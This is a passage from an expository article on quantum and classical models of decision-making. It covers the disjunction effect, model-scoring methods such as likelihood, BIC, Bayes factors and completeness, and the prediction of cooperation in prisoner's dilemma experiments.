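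The smallest samples provide very little evidence about which model is right. If Hristova and Grinberg's 20 participants had made one choice each, a 95% confidence interval around the observed 88% would run from about 67% to 96%, which includes both the quarter law's prediction of 70% and the 2016 network's 90%. But the balanced network's prediction for Shafir and Tversky's experiment is 21 points too high, or about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the error.

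The known rates are also estimates, so any error in them affects the prediction. The 2016 network is especially sensitive to this, and a small sampling error could have turned its best-known success into a failure. Of Shafir and Tversky's players, 97% defected after learning that the other player had defected, with a standard error of about 2 points if the 80 players made one choice each. If the rate had been 95%, r would have fallen from 0.245 to 0.185, the network would have used a different formula, and its prediction would have jumped from 64% to 82%.

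### Faults in the published tables

Modellers often copy choice rates from earlier modelling papers rather than from the original experiments, so they repeat any errors in the earlier papers' tables.

Some rows average over games with different payoffs. Li and Taplin's 72% comes from seven games, in which the defection rate in the unknown condition ranged from 60% to 87%. Moreira and Wichert count three of the seven as showing no violation of the sure-thing principle. Their network's predictions are too high for some games and too low for others, so its error is less than 1 point for the average rate but averages 4.7 points for individual games. Scoring the network only on the average row makes it look about six times as accurate as it is for single games. *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) makes clear that the experiments in the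 table also used different payoffs from one another. None of the three models in the comparison takes payoffs into account.

The gamble rows combine whole experiments. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* lists the results separately, which shows what went into each average. Tversky and Shafir's row averages their within-subjects and between-subjects versions, which had 311 participants in total, but the sample size given is 98, the number in the within-subjects version alone. The row also leaves out their third version, in which participants saw all three questions together and 84% accepted when the result was unknown.

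The 41% in Lambdin and Burdsal's row obscures even more, because it averages 38%, 24% and 60% from three experiments. A model that predicts 41% exactly is off by 3, 17 and 19 percentage points on the individual experiments. Two of the three used weighted dice and different bets, but the classical average in the table still gives winning and losing equal weight, as if the first bet had been a fair coin toss.

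In the prisoner's dilemma, assuming that players consider the other player's two moves equally likely increases the classical rule's error. With the most favourable weights for each experiment, the classical prediction would equal the lower of the two rates observed when the other player's move is known, and the mean absolute error would be about 12 points instead of 16. Roughly a quarter of the classical error could therefore come from the assumed beliefs, although choosing weights this way would mean fitting them to the data.

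Another mistake is to combine results from players who guessed their opponent's move with results from players who were told it. Croson's participants guessed, so Moreira and Wichert leave her experiment out of their main comparison. But they include it in the averages used in their worked example. With her experiment included, the average defection rate in the unknown condition is 64%, and the network's prediction is 8 points too high. Without her experiment, the average is 72%, and the network then predicts 76%, which is 4 points too high.

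*Uncertainty measurement with belief entropy on interference effect in Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* (Huang, Yang and Jiang, 2017) copies this table without Croson's row but keeps the average that includes it. The paper then uses that average to demonstrate its own model, which replaces the cosine of the phase with a measure of uncertainty calculated from the known rates.

Croson's results also appear under conflicting labels in the 2016 paper. One table gives defection rates of 67% among people who guessed "defect" and 32% among those who guessed "cooperate". A later table splits these averages into two games, but lists 17% and 47% under "defect" and 68% and 65% under "cooperate". Since 17 and 47 average to 32, the later table must have the "defect" and "cooperate" labels swapped in both games if the first table is right. The mistake does not affect an average that weights the two guesses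 equally, but it would lower an average weighted by the participants' actual guesses from 52% to 47%.

Copying errors also affect the scores. Moreira and Wichert's final comparison gives the network's prediction for Lambdin and Burdsal as 40.85%, almost exactly the observed 41%. Earlier in the paper, they say the network's prediction for this experiment cannot go below 45.93%, and their rule gives 45.9%. Wichert and colleagues repeated the lower figure in 2020. With the correct figure, the network's mean absolute error for the gamble rises from 3 to about 4.5 points, and its advantage over the balanced network disappears.

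Which results are included can also determine which model fits best. Huang and colleagues report an average fit error of 4.9% for their model and 7.2% for the 2016 network. Their comparison includes three of Li and Taplin's seven games, the 2006 experiment, and Hristova and Grinberg's experiment, but omits Shafir and Tversky's. For Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the Huang formula gives a defection rate of 52%, which is 11 percentage points too low. Adding this result raises the Huang model's average fit error to 7.0% and lowers the network's to 6.3%.

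### A later model on the same data

*Brainwave Phase Stability*, published in 2022, proposes that decisions arise from interfering electromagnetic waves in the brain. For scoring, what matters is how the model sets the phase. Its author first calculated the phase needed to match the observed unknown rate in each experiment, then looked for a formula that would produce similar phases from the known rates. The formula for both games is

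θ = 180° − θ₂/2

where θ₂ is another phase, calculated from the least common choice in the known conditions. The paper calls the model predictive, but the unknown rates it matches are the ones that guided the choice of formula.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper uses each of Li and Taplin's seven games separately, which avoids the problem of averaging. The table below compares the model's errors on these games with those of the other rules. The last row shows the error expected from a perfect model with 30 people per game. Every published rate is a multiple of 1/30, within rounding, which suggests that each person made one choice per game and condition.

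| Rule | Mean absolute error on seven games |
|---|---|
| 2016 network | 4.7 points |
| Brainwave model | 5.3 points |
| Classical average | 7.2 points |
| Mean of the other six games | 8.8 points |
| Quarter law | 17.8 points |
| A perfect model, on average | 6.4 points |

The two interference models with adjustable phases score slightly better than the classical average, though all three are about as close to the data as a perfect model would be. These games can rule out the quarter law, but they can't show that the brainwave model or the 2016 network is better than the average of the two known rates.

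For the gamble, the brainwave paper started with nine experiments and dropped two after calculating the fit. One was Tversky and Shafir's version with all the questions on one page, where the model predicts 46% and the observed rate was 84%. There is a reasonable argument for treating that version separately, since participants could compare their answers, but dropping it after seeing the poor fit weakens the result. The paper reports an average relative error of 6% for the remaining seven experiments, but its printed predictions give about 9%. The printed prediction for Tversky and Shafir's within-subjects version is also wrong. The formula gives 45%, not 40%, and correcting this raises the average error to about 11%.

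### A procedure for an honest score

1. Write down the complete rule before looking at the results to be predicted, including any thresholds, the weights on the two possible events and the reasons for excluding an experiment. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* came close to this with its fixed phase of 107°.
2. Take the rates from the original reports of the experiments. Give each experiment and each payoff table its own row, keep guessed moves apart from told ones, and record how many people took part and how many choices each of them made.
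3. If no new data are available, set the rule using some experiments and score it on others. Hold back whole experiments, because several games played by the same people are not independent tests.
4. Calculate the mean absolute error in percentage points. Do the same for the classical average and for the mean of the experiments used to set the rule.
5. Simulate new samples of the same size for all three conditions, recalculating the prediction each time from the simulated known rates. This shows how much of the error, and of the difference between models, could be due to chance.
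6. Publish the prediction for every row, including the failures, and check whether the ranking of the models changes when any single experiment is left out.

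## Comparing models on individual choices

Group rates are easier for a model to match than each person's record of choices, and a mean absolute error counts a rate from 20 people as heavily as a rate from 400. Suppose one model assumes that everyone accepts each gamble independently with probability one half, and another assumes that half of the people always accept and the rest never do. Both predict an acceptance rate of 50%, but the probability that a given person accepts ten gambles in a row is about one in a thousand under the first model and one half under the second.

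### Likelihood and the penalty for parameters

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it assigns to the choices people actually made. Suppose model A predicts that a person will accept each gamble with a probability of 0.6, and model B predicts 0.4. The person accepts seven gambles out of ten. If the choices are independent, the likelihoods are

A: 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ = 0.00179

B: 0.4⁷ × 0.6³ = 0.00035

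The choices are about five times as likely under A. Each acceptance multiplies this ratio by 1.5, and each refusal divides it by 1.5. With 70 acceptances out of 100, the choices would be about 11 million times as likely under A.

A model with more adjustable parameters can usually reach a higher likelihood, even if the extra parameters only capture chance. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty:

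BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + k × ln(N)

where k is the number of parameters fitted to the data and N is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. Without a penalty, A scores 12.6 and B scores 15.9. If A had needed one fitted parameter to arrive at 0.6, its penalty would be ln(10) = 2.3, and its lead would shrink from 3.2 to 0.9. With two fitted parameters, A would lose.

### The Bayes factor

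BIC counts every parameter equally, even though some can barely change a model's predictions and others can let it predict almost anything. The Bayes factor accounts for this difference. It is the ratio of two models' likelihoods, each averaged over all the model's possible parameter values instead of taken at the best-fitting values. The average is weighted by a prior, in which the modeller must state how plausible each value is before the data come in. Someone who thought two models equally plausible before seeing a Bayes factor of 5 should then consider the favoured model five times as plausible as the other.

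Suppose that in model C the person has a fixed but unknown probability of accepting, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The best value, 0.7, gives a likelihood of 0.0022, which is higher than A's. But the average likelihood over the prior is only 0.00076, because most other values fit the observed choices poorly and make different results more likely. The Bayes factor therefore favours A by 2.4 to 1.

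The result depends on the prior. If C's prior covered only values from 0.6 to 0.8, its average likelihood would be 0.0021, and C would narrowly beat A with the same data and formula. A Bayes factor therefore compares models together with their priors, and a modeller who picks a prior after seeing the data can bias the result.

### Three models of the two-stage gamble

Broekaert and colleagues compared a logistic, a Markov and a quantum model on the results of their second experiment, which varied the payoffs and the order of the known and unknown blocks. They designed the models to be as alike as possible. In all three, the appeal of the second gamble changes linearly with the size of the payoffs, with separate lines for a win and a loss. In all three, too, other gambles in the same block blur what a person has learned about the first result, and experience from the first block carries over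 into the second.

Each model has nine parameters. Four set the two lines and a fifth sets how strongly choices respond to them. In the logistic model, the other four are weights that mix the appeal of gambling after a win with its appeal after a loss. The Markov and quantum models use the four states from earlier (won or lost, combined with accept or refuse). One of their remaining parameters sets how quickly people switch between states, two set how much the other gambles blur the information, and one sets the carry-over. The carry-over parameter is a weight on the two known starting states in the Markov model and a phase between them in the quantum model, where the phase lets them interfere.

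The researchers fitted the models by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the data most probable. They fitted 30 acceptance rates (three conditions, five payoff sizes and two orders) for each of their two groups, the less and the more risk averse. The comparison therefore uses far more than three rates, but it cannot show which model describes any one person, because the researchers did not fit each person separately.

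The score, G, is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model and a perfect match to the rates, so a model that matched them perfectly would score zero. All three models have nine parameters, so the BIC penalty is the same for each and their ranking depends only on G.

| | Logistic | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less risk averse** | 62.15 | 70.96 | 18.96 |
| **More risk averse** | 61.00 | 52.77 | 23.23 |
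| **Total** | 123.15 | 123.73 | 42.19 |

If a model were correct and all choices were independent, G would average about 21 in each group (30 rates minus nine parameters). The quantum model scores close to that in both groups, and the other two score far above it. The gap of about 81 points in the totals means that the data are more than 10¹⁷ times as likely under the fitted quantum model as under either of the other two. That figure is too exact because each person made 15 related choices, but the quantum model clearly fits better.

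### What the two classical models cannot do

The main pattern the classical models miss is the high acceptance rate in the unknown condition when the unknown block came first. They also miss the unknown rate's small dip below both known rates among the more risk-averse people when the known block came first. Broekaert and colleagues expected both failures, since classical constraints keep each model's unknown rate between its known rates.

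In the logistic model, the appeal of gambling in the unknown condition is a weighted average of its appeal in the two known conditions, so the predicted acceptance rate must lie between the known rates. The Markov model is stricter. When the unknown block comes first, it predicts an unknown rate exactly halfway between the known rates at every payoff size, for the same reason as Pothos and Busemeyer's Markov model. With this block order and the original payoffs, the known rates were 58% and 65%. If the model matched those rates, it would predict an unknown rate of about 61.5%, but the observed rate was 70%.

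This may also explain why the quantum model's lead over each rival is larger in the less risk-averse group, even though that group showed no significant disjunction effect in either direction. People in that group accepted clearly more often after a loss than after a win, and their acceptance rate when the outcome was unknown tended to be near the higher of the two. A model that always predicts the midpoint will do badly there, even though the unknown rate stays within the classical range.

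The three models have the same number of parameters but differ in flexibility. BIC cannot account for this difference. A Bayes factor could, but it would require priors for all nine parameters.

### Planned and final choices

Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer designed an experiment on dynamic inconsistency, which means planning one choice and then making another. It provides richer data on each person. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) describes the procedure. Each of 100 participants had to play a gamble once and could then accept or refuse a second round of it. Before the first round, they planned what they would do after a gain and after a loss. They then played the first round, saw the result and made the final choice. Their pay depended on their decisions.

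The experiment used 17 gambles, including one for practice. Each gave equal chances of winning and losing, with possible gains from 80 to 200 and losses from 100 to 220. Participants faced the 16 main gambles twice, in separate blocks, which gives 33 pairs of planned and final choices per person. The model comparisons use only the plan for the result that occurred.

People changed their minds in a consistent direction, becoming more cautious after a gain and taking more risks after a loss, as Barkan and Busemeyer had found earlier in *Changing plans*. Typically, someone planned to play again after a gain but refused after experiencing the gain.

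Barkan and Busemeyer (2003), in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, compared two explanations. One is that experiencing a result changes how likely people think they are to win the next round, and the other is that it shifts the reference point from which they judge gains and losses. The second fitted better. It applies to plans the same prospect theory account that Tversky and Shafir used for the unknown condition. People value the second round by itself when they are planning, but after playing the first round they add its result to every possible outcome of the second.

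### The quantum model against the reference-point model

In *Bayesian model comparison favors quantum over standard decision theory account of dynamic inconsistency* (2015), Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin used these data to compare the reference-point model with a quantum one, and found more support for the quantum model. Fisher and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on the same 100 people and added a third model, a version of the priority heuristic. In this heuristic, people compare the worst outcomes first, then the chances of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stop as soon as one option is clearly better.

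The quantum model has the same structure as Pothos and Busemeyer's. A person who is planning starts in a superposition of "gain" and "loss", and seeing the result removes one of them. The planned acceptance rate is the average of the two final rates plus an interference term, whose size depends on a parameter γ.

The quantum and reference-point models each have four parameters, three of which they share: α, the exponent of the value function; λ, the extra weight on losses; and r, the probability that a person repeats the plan without reconsidering it. The fourth parameter is γ in the quantum model. In the reference-point model it is η, which sets how strongly choices respond to differences in value.

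The repetition parameter, r, matters because people want to be consistent. Suppose a model predicts that someone plans to accept with probability 0.5 and, when deciding afresh after a gain, accepts with probability 0.4. If r is 0.5, the chance of planning to accept and then refusing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Without repetition it would be 0.30. Measuring how often people switch requires pairing each person's plan with their final choice, because separate group rates for plans and final choices don't contain that information.

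Fisher and colleagues used two sets of priors to see how much the choice mattered.

| Parameter | Moderately informed prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| **α** (both models) | Normal, centre 1, spread 1, limited to 0–3 | 0 to 3 |
| **λ** (both models) | Normal, centre 1, spread 2, limited to 1–6 | 1 to 6 |
| **r** (both models) | Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| **γ** (quantum) | Normal, centre 0, spread 10 | −20 to 20 |
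| **η** (reference point) | Normal, centre 1, spread 0.5, limited to 0–2 | 0 to 2 |

For each participant, they calculated every model's average likelihood and converted the three values into probabilities, treating the models as equally plausible beforehand. With three models, these probabilities are more convenient than a Bayes factor for each pair and contain the same information. The table gives the share of participants for whom each model was most probable.

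| | Quantum | Reference point | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderately informed priors** | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| **Uniform priors** | 74% | 11% | 15% |

The quantum model is the most probable of the three for most people under both sets of priors, though the change of priors reduced its share by eight percentage points. The most probable model can still be wrong, and Fisher and colleagues found that all three predicted less variation between gambles than there was. The quantum model's main weakness was in the pairs where people changed their minds. These are the choices it was meant to explain, though it still did better on them than the other two models.

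Each person's repeated choices also made it possible to test the simplest version of the heuristic for all parameter values at once. For 13 gambles, that version implies that everyone truly prefers to refuse, both when planning and at the end. If so, and if people err no more than half the time, accepting on all four occasions can't be more common than refusing on all four. The data contradicted this for eight of the 13 gambles.

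### How the priors affect the result

A gamble that wins or loses 200 shows what the priors do to the reference-point model. When planning, the difference in value between accepting and refusing is ½ × 200^α × (1 − λ). After a gain, accepting leads to 400 or nothing and refusing keeps 200, so the difference is ½ × 400^α − 200^α. The model predicts that people become more cautious after the gain only if the second difference is smaller, which requires

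λ < 3 − 2^α

With the common exponent of 0.88, λ has to be below 1.16, far from the usual 2.25. Less than 4% of the prior weight falls on values that meet this condition under the uniform priors, and about 9% does under the moderately informed priors. For a participant who became more cautious after a gain, the reference-point model's likelihood is therefore averaged over many parameter values that predict the opposite. A prior that kept λ close to 1 would have given the model a higher average likelihood for such a participant.

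The quantum model avoids this difficulty without needing interference. If γ is zero, the planned rate for this gamble is the average of the final rates after a gain and after a loss. Whenever α is below 1, the rate after a gain is below one half and the rate after a loss is above it, whatever the value of λ. The planned rate lies between them, so the model predicts more caution than planned after a gain and more risk-taking after a loss, as observed. A third of the uniform prior has α below 1. At least part of the quantum model's advantage could therefore come from this averaging.

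### Objections to the choice of rival

These comparisons can show that a quantum model beats a particular classical model, but critics can always ask whether a better classical model was available. For the planning experiment, an obvious candidate is the quantum model with γ fixed at zero, which obeys the law of total probability. Fisher and colleagues did not include it. Quantum modellers can partly answer this criticism, because they have estimated γ from data on changed plans and found values clearly different from zero. Those values are evidence against an equal average of the two final rates, but weaker evidence against classical models in general, since people who expect a gain more than a loss, or the reverse, would also depart from an equal average.

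For the two-stage gamble, one candidate is the Markov model with response noise that Broekaert and colleagues mention. Another is a model in which people become less willing to gamble as the session goes on. The Markov model that Broekaert and colleagues tested cannot represent this decline. It predicts the same average for the two known rates whichever block comes first, but with the original payoffs the observed average was about 67% when the known block came first and about 61% when it came second. Adding one parameter for the decline would shift the predicted unknown rate in the observed direction in both orders.

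With about 400 people in each group, such a parameter would add about 6 points to the BIC penalty for each group, or 12 in all. It would have to lower G by more than 12 to be worth including, and by about 94 for the Markov model to match the quantum one. That would be a large improvement from one parameter, but a decline affects all 30 rates in each group, so it is worth testing.

Matching the models is a fair way to begin because it isolates one difference between them. If researchers add parts to the classical model until it fits, they no longer know whether classical probability or the new parts produced the fit. But Broekaert and colleagues conclude that at least some decisions require quantum principles, and that conclusion needs more support than the failure of two models that could not have produced the main pattern.

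Costello, Watts and Fisher applied a more demanding test to a related problem, how people judge probabilities. They ran four experiments in which a quantum model and a classical model with random noise predicted different results. Both models can account for some departures from the usual rules of probability, so neither was ruled out before the experiments began.

### Objections to the parameters

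Another complaint is that the quantum parameters have little psychological meaning. A weight on losses has a recognisable meaning, and researchers can measure it in other tasks, but it is much harder to say what kind of person has a γ of 5 rather than −12. In quantum models of cognition, a parameter often has several separate peaks of plausible values, so very different values can explain the same person's choices about equally well. Fisher and colleagues therefore chose a method of calculation that can handle multiple peaks.

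The parts of the models also change from one paper to the next. Pothos and Busemeyer's model has a part that changes beliefs to match intended actions. Broekaert and colleagues replaced it with one that switches belief and action together, so that "won and accept" exchanges with "lost and refuse". Both papers model the same gamble, and they share two authors. If models with such different psychological explanations of the interference can both fit well, a good fit is poor evidence for either explanation.

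Defenders of quantum models reply that the parameters do stand for psychological ideas, such as uncertainty about which result occurred or the influence of earlier gambles. *Quantum Cognition*, a review in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, argues more broadly that quantum models give mathematical form to ideas that psychologists had expressed only informally, and that they connect findings that had seemed unrelated. This case would be more convincing if a parameter value estimated for a person in one task predicted that person's choices in another.

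It is also unclear when people should count as not knowing the outcome. In the original two-stage gamble, people who imagined that they had won were in a known condition, and Pothos and Busemeyer's model starts them in the "won" states. People in the planning experiment also imagined a gain, but the quantum model starts them in a superposition of gain and loss. One possible defence is that these people knew the first round had yet to take place, whereas Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that it was over. Both the quantum model and the reference-point model predict the same planned choice for a gain as for a loss. Each participant made both plans for every gamble, so researchers could help settle the question by checking whether the two plans agree.

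### Few independent replications

The evidence from individual choices comes from few experiments. A different team from Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin, Fisher and colleagues, provided a useful check on the calculations, but they analysed data from the same 100 people. Busemeyer also helped to run the planning experiment and worked on Broekaert and colleagues' comparison.

Supporters of quantum models can point to results from other tasks. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) had people watch evidence, rate a probability, watch more evidence and rate it again. Their Markov model predicted that giving the first rating would not affect the second, and their quantum model predicted that it would. They concluded that an accurate account of the results needs features of both models, so the experiment only partly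 supports the quantum model. The design is useful because the models differ in whether they predict an observable effect, as well as in how well they fit the data, but Busemeyer again led the research. A separate laboratory could provide a stronger replication by testing new participants and fixing the priors and the competing classical models before collecting any data.

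## Predicting choices in games the model has not seen

Fitting a model to some games and scoring it on others tests whether it works for new payoffs. This is a stricter test than scoring it only on new participants playing the same games. The prisoner's dilemma suits this test well because experimenters can vary its four payoffs widely, and economists have collected far more choices from it than the disjunction experiments provide.

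### Holding out choices and holding out games

The usual method is tenfold cross-validation. The modeller splits the data at random into ten parts, fits the model on nine and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. If the modeller splits the data by individual choice, every game appears in both the fitting data and the test data. A list of the defection rate in each game will then score very well, though it cannot predict choices in a game that is not on the list. Assigning all the choices from a game to the same part removes this advantage. A still harder test is to fit the model on one kind of game, such as games with little to gain from defecting, and predict choices in another kind.

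### Completeness

Even a good model will make errors, because people who face the same game choose differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's error with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

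A model no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that captures all the predictable variation scores 100%. The plain list described above, called a lookup table, provides an estimate of the best achievable error. This works only when there are many recorded choices for each game.

In one example, 179 students put a cash value on 50 lotteries. Predicting that students would value each lottery at its average payout gave a squared error of 103.81, a later version of prospect theory gave 67.38, and the lookup table gave 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Prospect theory's error was large, but almost all of it came from differences between people that no model could predict from the lotteries alone.

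Completeness also depends on which games the modeller includes. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of limited strategic reasoning on games with three moves per player. It was 97% complete for 175 games in which one move did much better than the others against a random opponent. It was only 67% complete for 161 games in which the players' highest combined payoff came from moves the model ruled out. In their example from the second group, two of the three moves form a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 100, 80, 60 and 0.

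The same problem can arise within a single disjunction experiment. If completeness uses squared errors, it simplifies for choice rates to

completeness = 1 − Σ(predicted rate − true rate)² / Σ(baseline rate − true rate)²

The table applies this to the original prisoner's dilemma, treating the observed rates as the true rates. The model repeats the two known rates and predicts their average for the unknown condition. The baseline is always 50%.

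| Condition | Observed | Model | Model's squared miss | Baseline's squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Told of defection** | 97% | 97% | 0 | 0.221 |
| **Told of cooperation** | 84% | 84% | 0 | 0.116 |
| **Not told** | 63% | 90.5% | 0.076 | 0.017 |
| **Total** | | | 0.076 | 0.353 |

The model is 79% complete overall, although it misses the disjunction effect entirely. Its completeness for the unknown condition alone is −347%, because the observed rate of 63% is much closer to a guess of 50% than to the model's prediction of 90.5%. A test of the disjunction effect therefore needs a separate score for the unknown condition.

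A high score can also come from flexibility. Nasu and Maruyama's classical model would be 100% complete for any single experiment, since it can match any three rates. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness, which is low when a model can approximate a wide range of made-up results. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines fit and flexibility in one score by averaging a theory's error over all the predictions it allows instead of using only the best-fitting one, much as a Bayes factor averages likelihoods. By either standard, a model that can fit any result gets little credit for fitting the disjunction effect.

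### Payoffs and cooperation in one-shot games

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, covering more than 3,500 participants, to find out which payoffs matter. She used three indices, shown below for the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25.

| Index | Formula | Value | Value with 100 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** of cooperating alone | (P − S)/P | 17% | 4% |
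| **Temptation** to defect on a cooperator | (T − R)/T | 12% | 5% |
| **Efficiency** of mutual cooperation | (R − P)/R | 60% | 26% |

Mengel found that risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained differences between games with a fixed number of rounds. In an article for the LSE Business Review, she illustrates low risk with the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, so splitting carries no extra risk, and contestants split surprisingly often.

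But that game is not a strict prisoner's dilemma, because P and S are equal. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that Mengel's data also include games that do not meet the two standard payoff conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. They reanalysed only the games that meet both conditions and found that neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect after accounting for efficiency.

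They then ran three experiments of their own, with 1,993 participants. In one, students and online workers each played eight games in which the three indices varied independently, and were not told the results between games. Cooperation rose with efficiency and fell with temptation, but did not depend on risk. In another, each person played only one of the eight games, and only efficiency had a significant effect. The temptation effect may therefore appear only when people can compare games.

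The most dependable predictor of cooperation in one-shot games is thus how much more each player earns when both cooperate than when both defect. A regression of this kind shows which payoffs are associated with cooperation, but it does not measure how closely a fitted model predicts choices in a new game. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the indices, as the last column shows, so a prediction could change if participants count an attendance fee as part of their winnings.

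### Repeated games

The largest collections come from repeated games, in which the same two people play until a random draw ends the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, assembled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, including some one-shot games for comparison. They reduce the four payoffs to two numbers:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P)

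The variable g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. For the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, g is 0.22 and ℓ is 0.11. People cooperated less in the first round when either number was higher, and more when the game was more likely to continue.

The last effect grew with experience. For games with g and ℓ of 0.5, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. The drop from 49% to 20% in games that will probably end after one round strengthens the suspicion that the fixed order of conditions exaggerated the effect in the 2006 disjunction experiment.

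Dal Bó and Fréchette also applied their estimates, which were based on thousands of people, to the payoffs of a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan that was not in their data. For people's first repeated game, they predicted cooperation rates of 49%, 55% and 62% at three different probabilities that the game would continue. The observed rates were 19%, 30% and 36%. The predicted increase was about right, but the predicted rates were on average 27 percentage points too high. Roth and Murnighan's participants played against a programmed opponent and competed for a prize for the best player, and these differences in procedure may explain the gap.

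Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, found that a simple learning model predicted cooperation in new sessions at least as well as machine-learning methods. They extended Dal Bó and Fréchette's data to 232,298 choices by 2,612 people in 161 sessions. Their main payoff measure is

Δ = δ − (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

where δ is the chance of another round. The fraction is the chance at which a player would be indifferent between two strategies, always defecting and cooperating until someone defects, if half of the other players used each. For the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, this threshold is 25%.

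In the model, the probability of cooperating in the first round of a new repeated game is

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βΔ + experience))

Experience starts at zero. After each repeated game, it changes in proportion to the player's total payoff, rising if the player cooperated in the first round and falling if the player defected. With the fitted values and Δ = 0, a new player cooperates 43% of the time. This rises to 66% after five rounds of mutual cooperation. After the first round of a game, choices depend only on what happened in the previous round. The model has six parameters.

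Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder held out whole sessions, then repeated the test holding out whole groups of games with similar values of Δ. The table shows the typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation rate, calculated as the square root of their squared error.

| Method | New sessions | New kinds of game |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 23 points | 30 points |
| Regression on Δ | 14 points | 16 points |
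| Best machine-learning method | 12 points | 15 points |
| Learning model | 12 points | 13 points |

The learning model's squared error is 73% lower than that of the constant prediction for new sessions and 80% lower for new kinds of game. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder had too few data to estimate the best achievable error, so these figures are not completeness scores. The model's lead over the best machine-learning method was not significant for new sessions and narrowly missed significance for new kinds of game. In the latter test, the model did beat most of the other machine-learning methods. This agrees with the expectation in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) that economic models will carry over to new settings better than flexible algorithms.

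These data from repeated games do not test the known conditions. After a round of mutual cooperation, people cooperated 97% of the time, whereas only 16% of Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated when told that the other player had cooperated. Players in the repeated games know the other player's last move but not the current one, and their choices can affect later rounds.

### Neural networks and many different games

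In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) returned to one-shot play but used many more games. They used 2,416 computer-generated games in which each player chose between two moves, counting each player's side as a separate game, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and learned no results until the end.

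The researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people choose each move from the eight payoffs. They measured completeness on held-out games, with random play as 0% and the network's accuracy as 100%. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, reached 22%. A model that assumes people expect their opponent to play at random, dislike risk and choose with some error reached 82%. It uses the logistic function from the prospect theory example, with a sensitivity η that is higher when people make fewer errors. When a second neural network set η separately for each game, completeness rose to 91%, and a version with three such networks reached 97%. People seem to make more errors in some games than in others, and Zhu and colleagues found that people also took longer over games with features that predicted more errors. This supports Hristova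 and Grinberg's view that complexity matters, though here the complexity comes from the payoffs and not from missing information about the other player.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) list the errors behind these scores in their preprint. The squared error was 0.0875 for random play, 0.0218 for the 82% model and 0.0073 for the neural network, which correspond to typical misses of 30, 15 and 9 percentage points. Each game had only about 39 choices, so sampling error alone would give a perfect model a typical miss of about 6.5 points. The neural network is therefore close to the limit, and using that limit instead of the network's error would lower the completeness scores only slightly.

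The Nash equilibrium's score is less trustworthy. The equilibrium's predictions typically missed by 40 points, which is worse than random play, so its completeness would be about −94% if measured by squared error. The score is positive because it uses only R², which here must measure correlation and so doesn't penalize predictions for being too extreme.

In the preprint's second test, the researchers fitted the models to the main experiment and then predicted choices in 500 new games played by 1,008 new people. The 82% model was typically off by 14 points and the version with three networks by 9 points, so both predicted the new games well. The error listed for the plain neural network, including its margin of error, is identical to the one from the main experiment, which may be a copying mistake.

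These scores depend very little on how well a model predicts choices in the prisoner's dilemma. A model could get all of those choices wrong and still be almost fully complete. To avoid filling the set with easy games, Zhu and colleagues generated only three games of each type in which both players have a dominant move. The prisoner's dilemma is one such type, so only about 230 of the 93,460 choices should come from it.

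The prisoner's dilemma also gives reason to doubt the 82% model. Defecting earns more whatever a player expects the other to do, so the model treats all cooperation as error and always predicts a defection rate above 50%. Croson's players who made no guess defected only 22.5% and 37.5% of the time, rates the model could not predict for any value of η.

These models also cannot produce a disjunction effect as they stand. Zhu and colleagues never told players the other player's move, so they had no reason to include that information as an input. A neural network that takes only the payoffs as input must give the same prediction in all three conditions. The 82% model could represent a known move as a belief held with certainty, but if η were the same in every condition, the predicted rate for an unknown move would lie between the rates for the two known moves. To produce the effect, the model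 would need a lower η when the move is unknown, which would turn the idea that uninformed players are confused into a testable prediction.

### Language models trained on human choices

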